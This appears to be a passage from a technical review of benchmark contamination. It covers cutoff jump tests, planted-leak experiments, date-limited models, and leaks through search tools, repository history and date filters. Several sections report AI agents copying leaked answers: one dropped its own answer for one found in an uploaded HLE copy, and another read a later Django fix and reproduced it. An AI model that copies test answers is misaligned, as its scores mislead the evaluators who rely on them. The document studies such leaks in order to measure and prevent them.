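GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034 when measured against MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Those models may have learned the same 2025 outcomes, in which case subtracting their scores would also remove part of GPT-5.5's gain from the leak, so the archived forecasts are the better reference. The results are good evidence that leaked outcomes near its cutoff raise GPT-5.5's backtest scores, but by how much is uncertain. Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a sign of contamination, not an accusation against OpenAI.

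### The same test on programming problems

Zhang and Stadie also applied the jump test to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, where earlier work had suggested contamination. GPT-4o had a jump of 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither had a significant jump at any other date tested. The comparison models had cutoffs in 2025, after nearly all the problems appeared, so a general rise in difficulty doesn't explain the jumps.

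The researchers call this a positive control, meaning a case where the test should find something. It is a rather weak control, because much of the earlier evidence about GPT-4o also came from a drop at the cutoff. When they compared problems of equal difficulty, the result for GPT-4o barely changed, while Claude's fell to 7.9 points and narrowly lost statistical significance.

Newer models gave less clear results. GPT-5-Mini and a version of Kimi K2 had no significant jump. DeepSeek-V3 had its largest jumps two or three months before its stated cutoff of July 2024, which might mean that its training data tailed off gradually. GPT-5 had a significantly negative jump of 11.9 points because the comparison models improved more than it did on the later problems. A leak could not cause this, since remembering solutions would have had to make GPT-5 worse. The assumption that all the models' scores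 would change equally without a leak was therefore false.

### What a null result permits

A test that finds no significant jump may have missed a small one. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true jump that a test would find significant 80% of the time, is 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. The multiplier 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors an estimate needs to be significant at the usual 5% level, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to reach that threshold 80% of the time. With a standard error of 0.02, the minimum detectable effect is 0.056, and a true jump of 0.03 would be significant in only about a third of tests.

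The minimum detectable effects for the forecasting tests range from 0.046 to 0.111, but leaks with smaller effects could still matter. Suppose a model would have a Brier score of 0.15 without leakage, and traces of later news move each forecast a tenth of the way to the actual outcome. The score becomes 0.9² × 0.15, or about 0.12, an improvement of almost 0.03. All of the forecasting tests would probably miss this, though it could easily change which of two models ranks higher.

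The interval around an estimate is more informative than the word "null". In the test against other models, the interval for GPT-5.5 has an upper end of 0.070, so the data are evidence against a larger jump, provided the comparison models are suitable. The result doesn't rule out a smaller jump, or a leak among questions that resolved long before the cutoff.

The condition about the comparison models also matters. Zhang and Stadie calculated that GPT-5.4's genuine lead over those models would have to grow by 0.016 a month to hide a leak of 0.05. They estimated the actual growth at 0.005 a month, but the interval ran from −0.010 to 0.021, so they couldn't rule out growth of 0.016.

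The tests leave out many current models. Claude Opus 4.7 served only as a comparison model, so no Claude model's forecasting scores have been compared before and after its own cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro had too few questions from before its cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than any model in the study. Zhang and Stadie's questions end in July 2026, only about a month after Fable 5.1's cutoff, so a test covering 90 days on each side of that cutoff would need questions that resolved through September.

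## Experiments with planted leaks and date-limited models

In all the tests so far, researchers start with a finished model and try to infer how its training data affected its score. Researchers who train the model themselves can instead choose the data. Some have planted a known leak and measured how much it changes the score, while others have excluded everything written after a certain date.

### Test questions inserted at random

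Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models from scratch on the same web text, but inserted extra passages into the text for one model in each pair. These passages included questions and answers from benchmarks such as MMLU and PIQA. The researchers inserted each question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. They first removed web documents that matched the insertions, so they knew the number of copies fairly exactly.

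The GPT-3 developers couldn't tell whether the questions they flagged were contaminated or just easy. Choosing at random which questions to copy solves this problem, because the copied questions are then no easier than the others, except by chance.

Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the published results for the largest pair, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. They averaged accuracy over four benchmarks. In the table, 0.01 is one percentage point.

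| Copies of each question | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contaminated model minus clean twin | −0.022 | −0.010 | +0.053 | +0.186 | +0.358 | +0.381 |
| The same, minus the difference at 0 copies | 0 | +0.011 | +0.075 | +0.207 | +0.380 | +0.403 |
| Contaminated model minus its own score at 0 copies | 0 | +0.017 | +0.065 | +0.216 | +0.394 | +0.413 |

The middle row is the main estimate. The two models differ by 0.022 even on questions that neither trained on, so Zhang and Stadie subtract that difference. The gain from one copy is too small to distinguish from zero, but sixteen copies add about 21 points. The last fourfold increase in copies adds only two points, presumably because the model already answers most of those questions correctly.

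The same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found higher accuracy on three benchmarks after a single copy. When they inserted the passages only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run. Both results fit the fading that Bordt and colleagues measured. Larger models memorised passages from fewer copies.

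Contamination mostly improved accuracy only on the copied questions. On questions from the same benchmarks that had not been planted, the contaminated models did little or no better than their uncontaminated counterparts, and they did worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. Wei and colleagues planted some WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice format and tested them in fill-in-the-blank format. Accuracy on these fell as the number of copies rose. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions also could not answer the originals.

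That last result seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that models gained a great deal from translated test sets, but the two experiments trained their models differently. Yao and colleagues repeatedly trained finished models on the translations, whereas all the insertions in *Hubble* together made up less than 0.1% of the training text. Reworded test items can inflate a score, but a few copies in pretraining may not be enough to do so.

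### A whole test set, copied up to 3,162 times

A model has to get hundreds of tokens right in a row to recite a worked solution, whereas in a multiple-choice test it only has to prefer one short answer to a few others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied contamination in tests that require written solutions. They used MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with solutions, and trained separate models with different numbers of copies of the test set in the training data, from 0 to 3,162. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters.

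With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. This threshold is specific to the experiment. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter. As a result, 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest's, which is more than one benchmark would take up in any real corpus.

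A single copy did lower the models' loss on the test set, which measures how badly they predict the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the uncontaminated models and extrapolated it to unlimited computing power. Almost every model trained with at least one copy had a loss below that limit. An extrapolation from five small models is shaky, but the result suggests that contamination can show up in a model's probabilities long before it affects the score.

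When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less. They conclude that the gains came from memorisation, not better reasoning. That is right for these models, but the models were too small to solve competition problems unaided, so they had little reasoning ability for the leaked copies to improve. A stronger model might use a partly remembered solution as a hint and still solve the reworded problem. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments cannot show how contamination interacts with real mathematical ability.

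The scores also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples according to its probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained with ten copies or fewer, but cut the scores of some heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

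Raising the sampling temperature disrupts memorised solutions, especially long ones. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised solution a probability of 99%. At temperature 0 it always reproduces the solution. At temperature 1 its chance of reproducing 100 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and its chance of reproducing 400 is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 2%. In the largest model trained with 316 copies, the same change in temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" because a model that can do the mathematics should lose less accuracy. After an unexpected word, it can finish the solution in a different way.

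Later training can also hide contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved the test loss of models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set, but worsened it for models trained on more, because they lost some of what they had memorised. A benchmark result that gets worse after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the loss of memorised test problems.

### Leaking a fact instead of a text

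*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh who compared n-gram rules) introduces tasks that a model can solve reliably only if someone has leaked the answer. Each task is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model is given four candidate values and a meaningless key. A private list links each key to the correct value. Nothing in the task reveals this link, so a model that hasn't trained on it has only a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

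Singh wrote 2,048 groups of tasks and used two base models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and each programming language, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a finished model. One adapter trained on the links for half of the tasks, and the other on the links for the remaining half. Every task therefore has a score with the leak and a score without it, and comparing the two cancels out the task's difficulty.

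Without the leak, accuracy was between 24.7% and 25.0%. The leak raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and all four intervals excluded zero. The gains were 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh renamed and restructured the underlying data or functions.

Rewording left most of the gain intact in *LeakScale* but removed it in the MATH experiment, probably because different things leaked. The small maths models had memorised strings of text, while the adapters had learned which value belongs to a key, and that link doesn't depend on how the task is phrased. *LeakScale* resembles temporal contamination in that the leaked information is a fact, although its tasks have no as-of date.

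These gains depend heavily on the settings. Each link appeared 64 times in training, yet accuracy rose by at most 11 of a possible 75 points. Singh used the adapters at reduced strength, with scale factors between 0.28 and 0.44, and ran one of the four combinations at a temperature of 1.8, which makes answers very random. The experiment gives strong evidence that a leaked fact can raise a score, but little information about how much any real leak has done so.

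### Twin models that differ only in the outcomes

Zhang and Stadie planted leaked answers to forecasting questions in a model's training data. They took the base version of Qwen3.5-35B and trained two copies of it further on the same 95 million tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. Into this text they mixed machine-written news reports and similar documents about 988 questions from ForecastBench. One copy's documents stated how each question had resolved, while the other copy was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed.

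To check the documents, the researchers required that a separate language model could answer each question from the version with the outcome but not from the version without it. They then randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its document. They had already excluded 115 questions that the base model answered confidently and correctly, since a leak could hardly improve those forecasts.

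The twin without outcomes is needed because a document can help a forecaster without revealing the result. On the questions covered by the documents, this twin's Brier score was 0.036 better than the original model's. Comparing the twin that learned the outcomes with the original model would have counted this gain from background knowledge as part of the leak's effect.

Comparing the twins isolates the effect of the outcomes. This effect was −0.003 at dose 0 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.017), about 0.01 at one copy, about 0.04 at sixteen and 0.063 at 64. The near-zero effect at dose 0 shows that the improvement was specific to the questions whose outcomes had leaked.

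The doses don't apply directly to ordinary pretraining. One document among 95 million tokens at the end of training probably has far more effect than one among trillions. But a major event produces thousands of reports, not all of them copies of the same text.

Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the twin that trained on them also became more inclined to answer "no" to everything. On later questions with no planted documents, its average probability of "yes" was almost 10 percentage points lower than the other twin's. This did little harm on the earlier questions, since most of them had resolved "no", but it worsened the Brier score by 0.028 on the later ones, 36% of which resolved "yes". A leak can therefore widen the gap by improving scores on earlier questions and worsening them on later ones, which helps explain why the jump test gave 0.052 for this twin when the average gain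 per question was only 0.024.

### Why half a leak gives most of the gain

Zhang and Stadie's blend formula leads to a simple law for the size of the inflation. Let h be the honest forecast, y the outcome (1 or 0) and w the share of the leak that the model uses. The forecast is

p = (1 − w) × h + w × y

Subtracting y from both sides gives the remaining error:

p − y = (1 − w) × (h − y)

The Brier score squares this error. If b₀ = (h − y)² is the honest score, the leaked score is (1 − w)² × b₀, and the inflation is the difference between them:

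b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

At w = 0.5, the factor w(2 − w) is 0.75, which is why moving halfway to the truth brought three quarters of the full gain in the recession example. If the forecast without the leak is 0.3 and the event happens, the score b₀ is 0.49, and a leak with w = 0.5 lowers it to 0.1225. With w = 0.1, the forecast moves only from 0.3 to 0.37, but the model still gets 19% of the full gain.

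The factor b₀ means that leaks matter most when the outcome is a surprise. If the forecast without the leak had been 0.9, its score would have been 0.01, and even a complete leak could not have improved it by more than 0.01. The average leakage rate over all questions does not show this difference.

The extra benefit comes from squaring the error, so it doesn't apply to tests that score answers as right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time without a leak, and a leak lets it reproduce the solution in half of its attempts. It then succeeds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% of the time. This gain of 35 percentage points is exactly half the 70-point gain from a leak that works on every attempt.

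Zhang and Stadie tested the law on the twins. They estimated w from how far the leak had moved the forecasts towards the outcomes, and got 0.24, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.42 for doses of 1, 4, 16 and 64 respectively. They then sorted the questions into fifths by the clean twin's error and predicted the inflation in each. At dose 64, the measured inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest, consistent with the law. The predictions fell within the measured intervals for four of the five groups at dose 16 and three at dose 64.

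The law fails mainly by overestimating inflation on the hardest questions. When the researchers split the questions into thirds instead of fifths at dose 64, they predicted an inflation of 0.185 in the hardest third but measured 0.112. In the hardest fifth, the measured inflation implies a w of 0.16, compared with about 0.5 in the three easiest fifths.

Evidence may move a forecast less when the model is confident in the wrong answer, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Suppose the leaked text triples the odds of an event that did happen. A forecast of 50% then rises to 75%, half the way to certainty (w = 0.5). A forecast of 10% rises only to 25%, a sixth of the way (w = 0.17). This would fit the estimates for the hardest and easiest questions, but it doesn't obviously explain why the law also overshot on the questions where human forecasters were least certain.

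Correcting a score with a single average w therefore tends to subtract too much for the hard questions. Zhang and Stadie call this the conservative direction. It is conservative when the claim is that a model forecasts well, but it favors the claim that leakage explains the model's score.

### Models that stop at a date

Instead of planting a leak, researchers can train a model only on text dated before a cutoff. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built ChronoGPT this way, along with a related family called ChronoBERT. They trained the earliest version on several passes through 7 billion tokens of text dated before 2000. They then continued training year by year on another 65 billion tokens, saving a version for every year up to 2024. This saves computing time, but later versions have had more training as well as newer text, so either could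 be the cause if they do better.

*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models separately, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens. It selected web pages by the year a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't describe anything that happened in 2016. This is safer than relying on the date printed on a document because, as He and colleagues point out, software for reading scanned pages can assign the wrong date, which would let later text through.

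Post-training can also introduce information from after a model's cutoff date, because people or recent models usually write the examples. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 whether each example contained anything unknown or unimportant before 2000. They kept about 425,000 examples that GPT-4.1 passed with full confidence, and used the same set for every version of ChronoGPT.

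Yan and colleagues made about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each cutoff year from that year's web pages. A recent language model wrote the pairs, and a script rejected any that contained a word not found in the source page, apart from a fixed list of words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This keeps a word like "Covid-19" out of the 2015 set. The recent model could still have picked out facts that only later turned out to be important, but that would be a much smaller leak.

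### Checking that nothing later got in

He and colleagues asked each ChronoGPT version to complete a list of US presidents and sentences about six major events, such as the outbreak of SARS in 2003. When the answer dated from before the version's cutoff, the models were right 67 times out of 83 for presidents and 76 out of 80 for events. They were never right when the answer dated from after the cutoff.

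Yan and colleagues measured perplexity on company headlines from each quarter, much as *Dated Data* did with Wikipedia. The 2020 model's perplexity began to rise steadily around its cutoff, and the other models showed the same pattern around theirs.

These checks would detect a large mistake, such as a whole year of misdated news. They could easily miss a few later documents about one company, because these would not help a model name a president and would barely change its average perplexity. The main reason to trust these models is how their developers selected the text.

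### What later text adds to stock predictions

Yan and colleagues used their models to estimate how much lookahead bias makes share price predictions look better than they are. The models rated 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. The clean run used the model version from the year before each set of headlines. The biased run used the 2024 version throughout, whose training data covered almost all the outcomes.

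A rise of one standard deviation in the rating was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher in the clean run and 33.0 basis points higher in the biased run. The Sharpe ratio, a trading strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, was 3.20 in the clean run and 3.65 in the biased run.

Their best-known figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (t = 10.65), comes from a different calculation:

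next-day return = β₁ × clean rating + β₂ × (biased rating − clean rating) + company effect + date effect + error

The premium is β₂ multiplied by a standard deviation. Yan and colleagues interpret it as the extra predictive power of the model trained on later text. However, β₂ is the coefficient on the biased rating when the clean rating is held constant, and it would be positive for ratings from almost any competent second model. Two models make different mistakes in reading a headline, so their ratings together predict the return better than either rating alone, even if neither model has any later information.

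The results for PIT, another family of date-limited models, suggest that this matters. PIT's premium is 40.1 basis points, although its predictive power rose only from 29.6 in the clean run to 32.7 in the biased run. Repeating the test with two versions that both predate the headline would show how much of the premium comes from having a second opinion. Until that is done, the 4.7 basis point increase for DatedGPT is a safer guide to the size of the effect, though some of it could come from the 2024 version being slightly better at reading headlines.

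For ChronoGPT, Yan and colleagues found no significant premium, which they attribute to its weak predictions overall. Earlier, He and colleagues had described the bias in this kind of task as "modest". In their test, strategies based on ChronoBERT had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80, not significantly different from the 4.90 for Llama 3.1, a model with over 50 times as many parameters and a cutoff of December 2023. However, He and colleagues converted the headlines to embeddings and fitted a regression to past returns, rather than asking the models for ratings. The regression can make up for a model's weaker understanding of the text. Their result and the DatedGPT result could both be right for the method that each team used.

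When He and colleagues later asked the models for ratings directly, the clean ChronoGPT versions had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 and Llama 3.2 3B had 1.76. They conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability (0.95/1.76) remains without leakage. The rest comes from both leakage and the larger model's greater ability. But Llama 3.2 1B, which could also have known most of the outcomes, scored only 0.38. By the same calculation, 250% of its predictability (0.95/0.38) would remain without leakage, so this percentage mostly reflects how capable the comparison model is.

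### Can a small model stand in for a leading one?

Date-limited models may be too weak for results from them to apply to leading models. The DatedGPT models score between 23% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while leading models score over 90%. In head-to-head comparisons, ChronoGPT's instruction-following versions won 13% to 17% of the time against a chat model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. A leading model would make better forecasts than these models without having seen the outcomes, and would probably also remember more outcomes.

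Yan and colleagues reply that they don't intend their models to replace leading ones. Their models can measure lookahead bias because of how they were trained, and no model that has already trained on later text can gain that property, however large it is. This justifies using them as baselines. A date-limited model shows how well a forecaster can score without knowing the outcomes, as one did when Arunkumar and colleagues tested models on central-bank text. If a leading model scores no higher, its score is no evidence of memory. If it scores higher, part of the difference may be skill, and a small baseline can't show how much.

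Larger date-limited models would narrow the gap. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) tested a commercial one described as having over 500 billion parameters, though on only five shares. But even a very large date-limited model would be out of date by the end of a long backtest.

### From a known dose to a closed model

The twin models share the same background knowledge, so the difference between them comes only from the planted outcomes, but those outcomes appear in artificial documents and in artificial amounts. Date-limited models train on real text in its natural proportions, but a later cutoff adds outcomes, background news and sometimes more training together, so comparing two versions doesn't isolate the leak's effect.

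Neither kind of experiment can measure the inflation in a closed model's score. To estimate it from the *Hubble* results, a tester would need to know how many copies of each question the developer's data contained, when in training they appeared and how much other text there was. The number of copies alone would not be enough. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest *Hubble* models. If only the share of the corpus mattered, Llama 3 would need 480 copies to match the effect of 16 in those models. But larger models memorise from fewer copies, and nobody has measured how corpus size and model size combine at the scale of a leading model.

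For temporal contamination, it is unclear what to count. A recession may appear in a thousand articles that each reveal a little of the outcome, and no experiment has established how many planted documents those articles are equivalent to. The w(2 − w) law doesn't settle this, because w depends on the model and the question. Zhang and Stadie apply their fitted values only to the twins. A developer could measure the effect in its own model by leaving a random selection of test questions, or of reports about past events, out of a training run, but outsiders can't do this.

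## Leaks through search tools and question selection

A model can also get the answer during the test, even if its training data contained neither the test item nor the outcome. Many systems now search the web or run commands before they answer. What they find enters the prompt without changing the model's parameters, so a training cutoff doesn't prevent this kind of leak and a membership test can't detect it. The way testers choose a forecasting question can also reveal its answer.

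### Finding the test on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) described the benchmark form of this problem, which they call search-time contamination. It occurs when a search returns material that derives from the test and contains clues to an answer. They studied three search agents from the company Perplexity. Search agents are language models that search the web before answering. One of the benchmarks was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts.

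A question counted as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. The rate was about 3.4% for HLE, about 1% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one log, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE that a user had uploaded, and gave that one instead.

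The contaminated questions might have been easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 percentage points. Since 3.4% of HLE's questions were affected, that drop lowers the score on the whole benchmark by about half a point.

The full effect could be larger, because the check looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Later pages had evidently helped, though some may have been legitimate sources. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

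Two common protections failed here. Benchmark authors often include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the data and exclude it from training, but some uploaders had removed it. Authors also require people to request access to a dataset, but anyone who gets access can post an unrestricted copy.

### Three levels of leakage

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage beyond Hugging Face and distinguished three levels of it, each with its own detector.

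| Level | What the agent finds | How the detector works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address suggests a benchmark or an exam site | It matches the address against a list of patterns |
| Question context | The wording of the question, without the answer | It measures the longest run of text that the page shares with the question |
| Explicit answer | The question together with the correct answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges the page |

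Human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the explicit-answer detections on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and all of them on Medbullets, a similar set. The detector found 83% of the leaks in the Medbullets questions that the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers report no such checks for the other two detectors. The first of those is probably prone to false alarms, because its patterns include common words such as "question" and "test".

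The main experiment ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that logs every step, on six medical and scientific benchmarks. The last column of the table covers all questions for which the agent found the explicit answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the answer was found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 91% | 97% |
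| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 87% | 95% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 95% | 98% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 41% | 74% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 25% | 100% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 76% | 89% |

Wang and colleagues write that accuracy exceeds 95% once the agent has the answer, however hard the task. That is roughly true of four benchmarks but not of MedXpertQA or Medbullets. One reason for the errors is that websites may list the answer options in a different order, so the agent can copy the wrong letter.

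They also report that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. This matches the difference between the agent's overall HLE score (24.8%) and its score on questions with no suspicious search result (20.8%). The comparison assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard. It probably overstates the inflation, because the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could raise its score by at most two points.

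The same comparison gives the opposite result on MedQA, where the agent scored 88.0% on questions with a suspicious search result and 92.8% on the others. An agent may search longer when a question is hard and so come across more exam sites. If so, splitting the questions by leakage also partly sorts them by difficulty.

Tracking the agent's answer to each question over time avoids this problem. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 8% of the time just before it found the leaked answer and 90% of the time just after. The researchers counted missing provisional answers as wrong, which somewhat exaggerates the rise, but the rise is so large that the agent very likely used what it found.

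An agent can often find leaked answers without its score rising much. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can have added very little.

Another commercial agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Wang and colleagues then tested Valyu on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in that database. Valyu had leaks on 65 of 100 questions according to their appendix, or 78% according to the main text. It is debatable whether all of these count as contamination, because a paper that existed before the test does not derive from it, and a good researcher would also find the right paper.

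Tests of web search can also have the opposite problem, when an agent can answer the questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 could answer 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a well-known search test, without tools when given four attempts at each. On new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without tools. But the new questions are also on Hugging Face, where a search agent could find them.

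### A later fix in the same repository

In coding tests, the two kinds of contamination can coincide. The SWE-bench family of tests gives an agent a copy of a real program from before its developers fixed a bug, and asks the agent to fix that bug. The program is stored in a repository, which records every change to the code, and some of the test copies also contained changes made after the starting date, including the developers' own fix. That fix is the test's reference answer, and it was made after the date at which the agent is supposed to be working.

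*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) documents a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the history of Django, a tool for building websites, and found and read the later fix. The model then wrote the same fix, including the explanatory comments.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured the effect on SWE-Bench-Pro by running the tasks with and without the later history. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.4 lost 3.3 points and Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7. Differences in difficulty can't explain these drops, because the tasks were identical in both runs. However, Opus 4.6 used the most obvious command for displaying the fix in only 4.7% of the tasks, less than the 6.9-point drop. It may have seen other fixes through different commands, or part of the drop may be chance.

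The effect also depends on whether an agent inspects the history. When the prompt told two Qwen models to do so, they scored 17 and 21 points higher with the later changes than without them.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found the same fault in a multilingual version of the test. The setup program had removed later changes from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. After the researchers removed later changes from all projects, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8.0 points lower. Deleting the later history prevents this leak unless the agent can also reach the project's web page.

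### Date filters in forecasting tests

A forecaster needs recent news, so many backtests let the model search the web but restrict the results to pages dated before the as-of date. If the restriction fails, the search returns information from after that date. This is temporal contamination even if the model's training stopped long before.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They set each filter to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page's information from after that day revealed about the outcome.

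| Most revealing page found for the question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least a weak hint | 94.1% of questions | 96.1% |
| At least strong evidence | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of the pages contained later information. The ratings matched human annotators' ratings on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. The shares in the table depend on the number of pages, so an agent that reads only ten would encounter fewer leaks.

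Leaks were more common for older as-of dates. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. They gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of pages and compared its Brier scores.

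| Pages given to the model | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints, strong evidence and answers | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Strong evidence and answers | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Only answers | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The clean pages hardly helped, while the strongly leaking ones more than halved the mean score. The model's median probability for what actually happened rose from about 68% to 88%. The mean stayed well above zero even when the pages contained the answer, so the model must still have been badly wrong on some questions. It may have misread or distrusted a page, or the page's rating, which came from the same model, may have been wrong.

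These results overstate the inflation in a typical backtest. The researchers chose questions with the worst kind of leak and gave the model only the leaking pages, whereas an ordinary search would mix them with dozens of clean ones. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark whose developers also tested their search tool on forecasting, gives a more realistic figure. On 150 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, a model with date-filtered search beat the market price by 0.052 in Brier score. When the search returned pages as they stood on the as-of date, the model only matched the market.

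### How later information gets past the filter

A search engine assigns a date to a page, but the text on the page can be newer. El Lahib and colleagues searched for evidence on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021. One result was a database of missile launches from 2017 that its editors kept updating through 2023. Other pages change automatically, such as a finance site's page of past share prices, which keeps the same address and date while its table grows every day.

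Material around an article can leak later information even if nobody has edited the article. The same missile search returned a 2016 article with nothing later in its main text, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023, which answered the question.

Checking the date printed on a page doesn't rule out leaks. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023.

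A page can also reveal an outcome by omission. One question, with a cutoff in 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war. No single sentence states the answer, so a filter that looks for such statements may miss the leak.

The hardest leak to remove is in the ranking of search results. Even when every page is old, later events have influenced how today's search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 and found results about US politics ranked prominently, although people began to associate the date with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. Those results would have given a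 forecaster in 2018 good reason to wonder about virology. These examples are hand-picked, and the researchers present the influence of later events on the rankings as a strong hypothesis.

### Filtering the results

Testers can add a second filter that checks the content of each search result. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, put a language model between the forecasting agent and the live web. This model receives the question, the cutoff date and the true answer, and removes anything that reveals the answer or carries a date after the cutoff.

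On 61 resolved questions, the filter lowered the scores of five agents by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Most of that drop probably came from blocked leaks, but the filter also removed some legitimate evidence. The researchers checked 150 outputs from the search tool and 150 from the tool that opens pages:

| Tool | Leaks blocked | Leaks missed | Clean items blocked | Clean items kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
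| Search results | 24 | 2 | 4 | 120 |
| Opened pages | 41 | 0 | 14 | 95 |

One leak the filter missed was a search result falsely dated 2019 that listed the most popular films of March 13–15, 2026. The question asked for the top film in a chart dated March 19, which covers that weekend, and the first film listed was the answer. The filter also wrongly blocked a magazine's predictions for the Oscar nominations because they correctly included the film in the question. The magazine had published them before the nominations, so a forecaster could fairly have used them.

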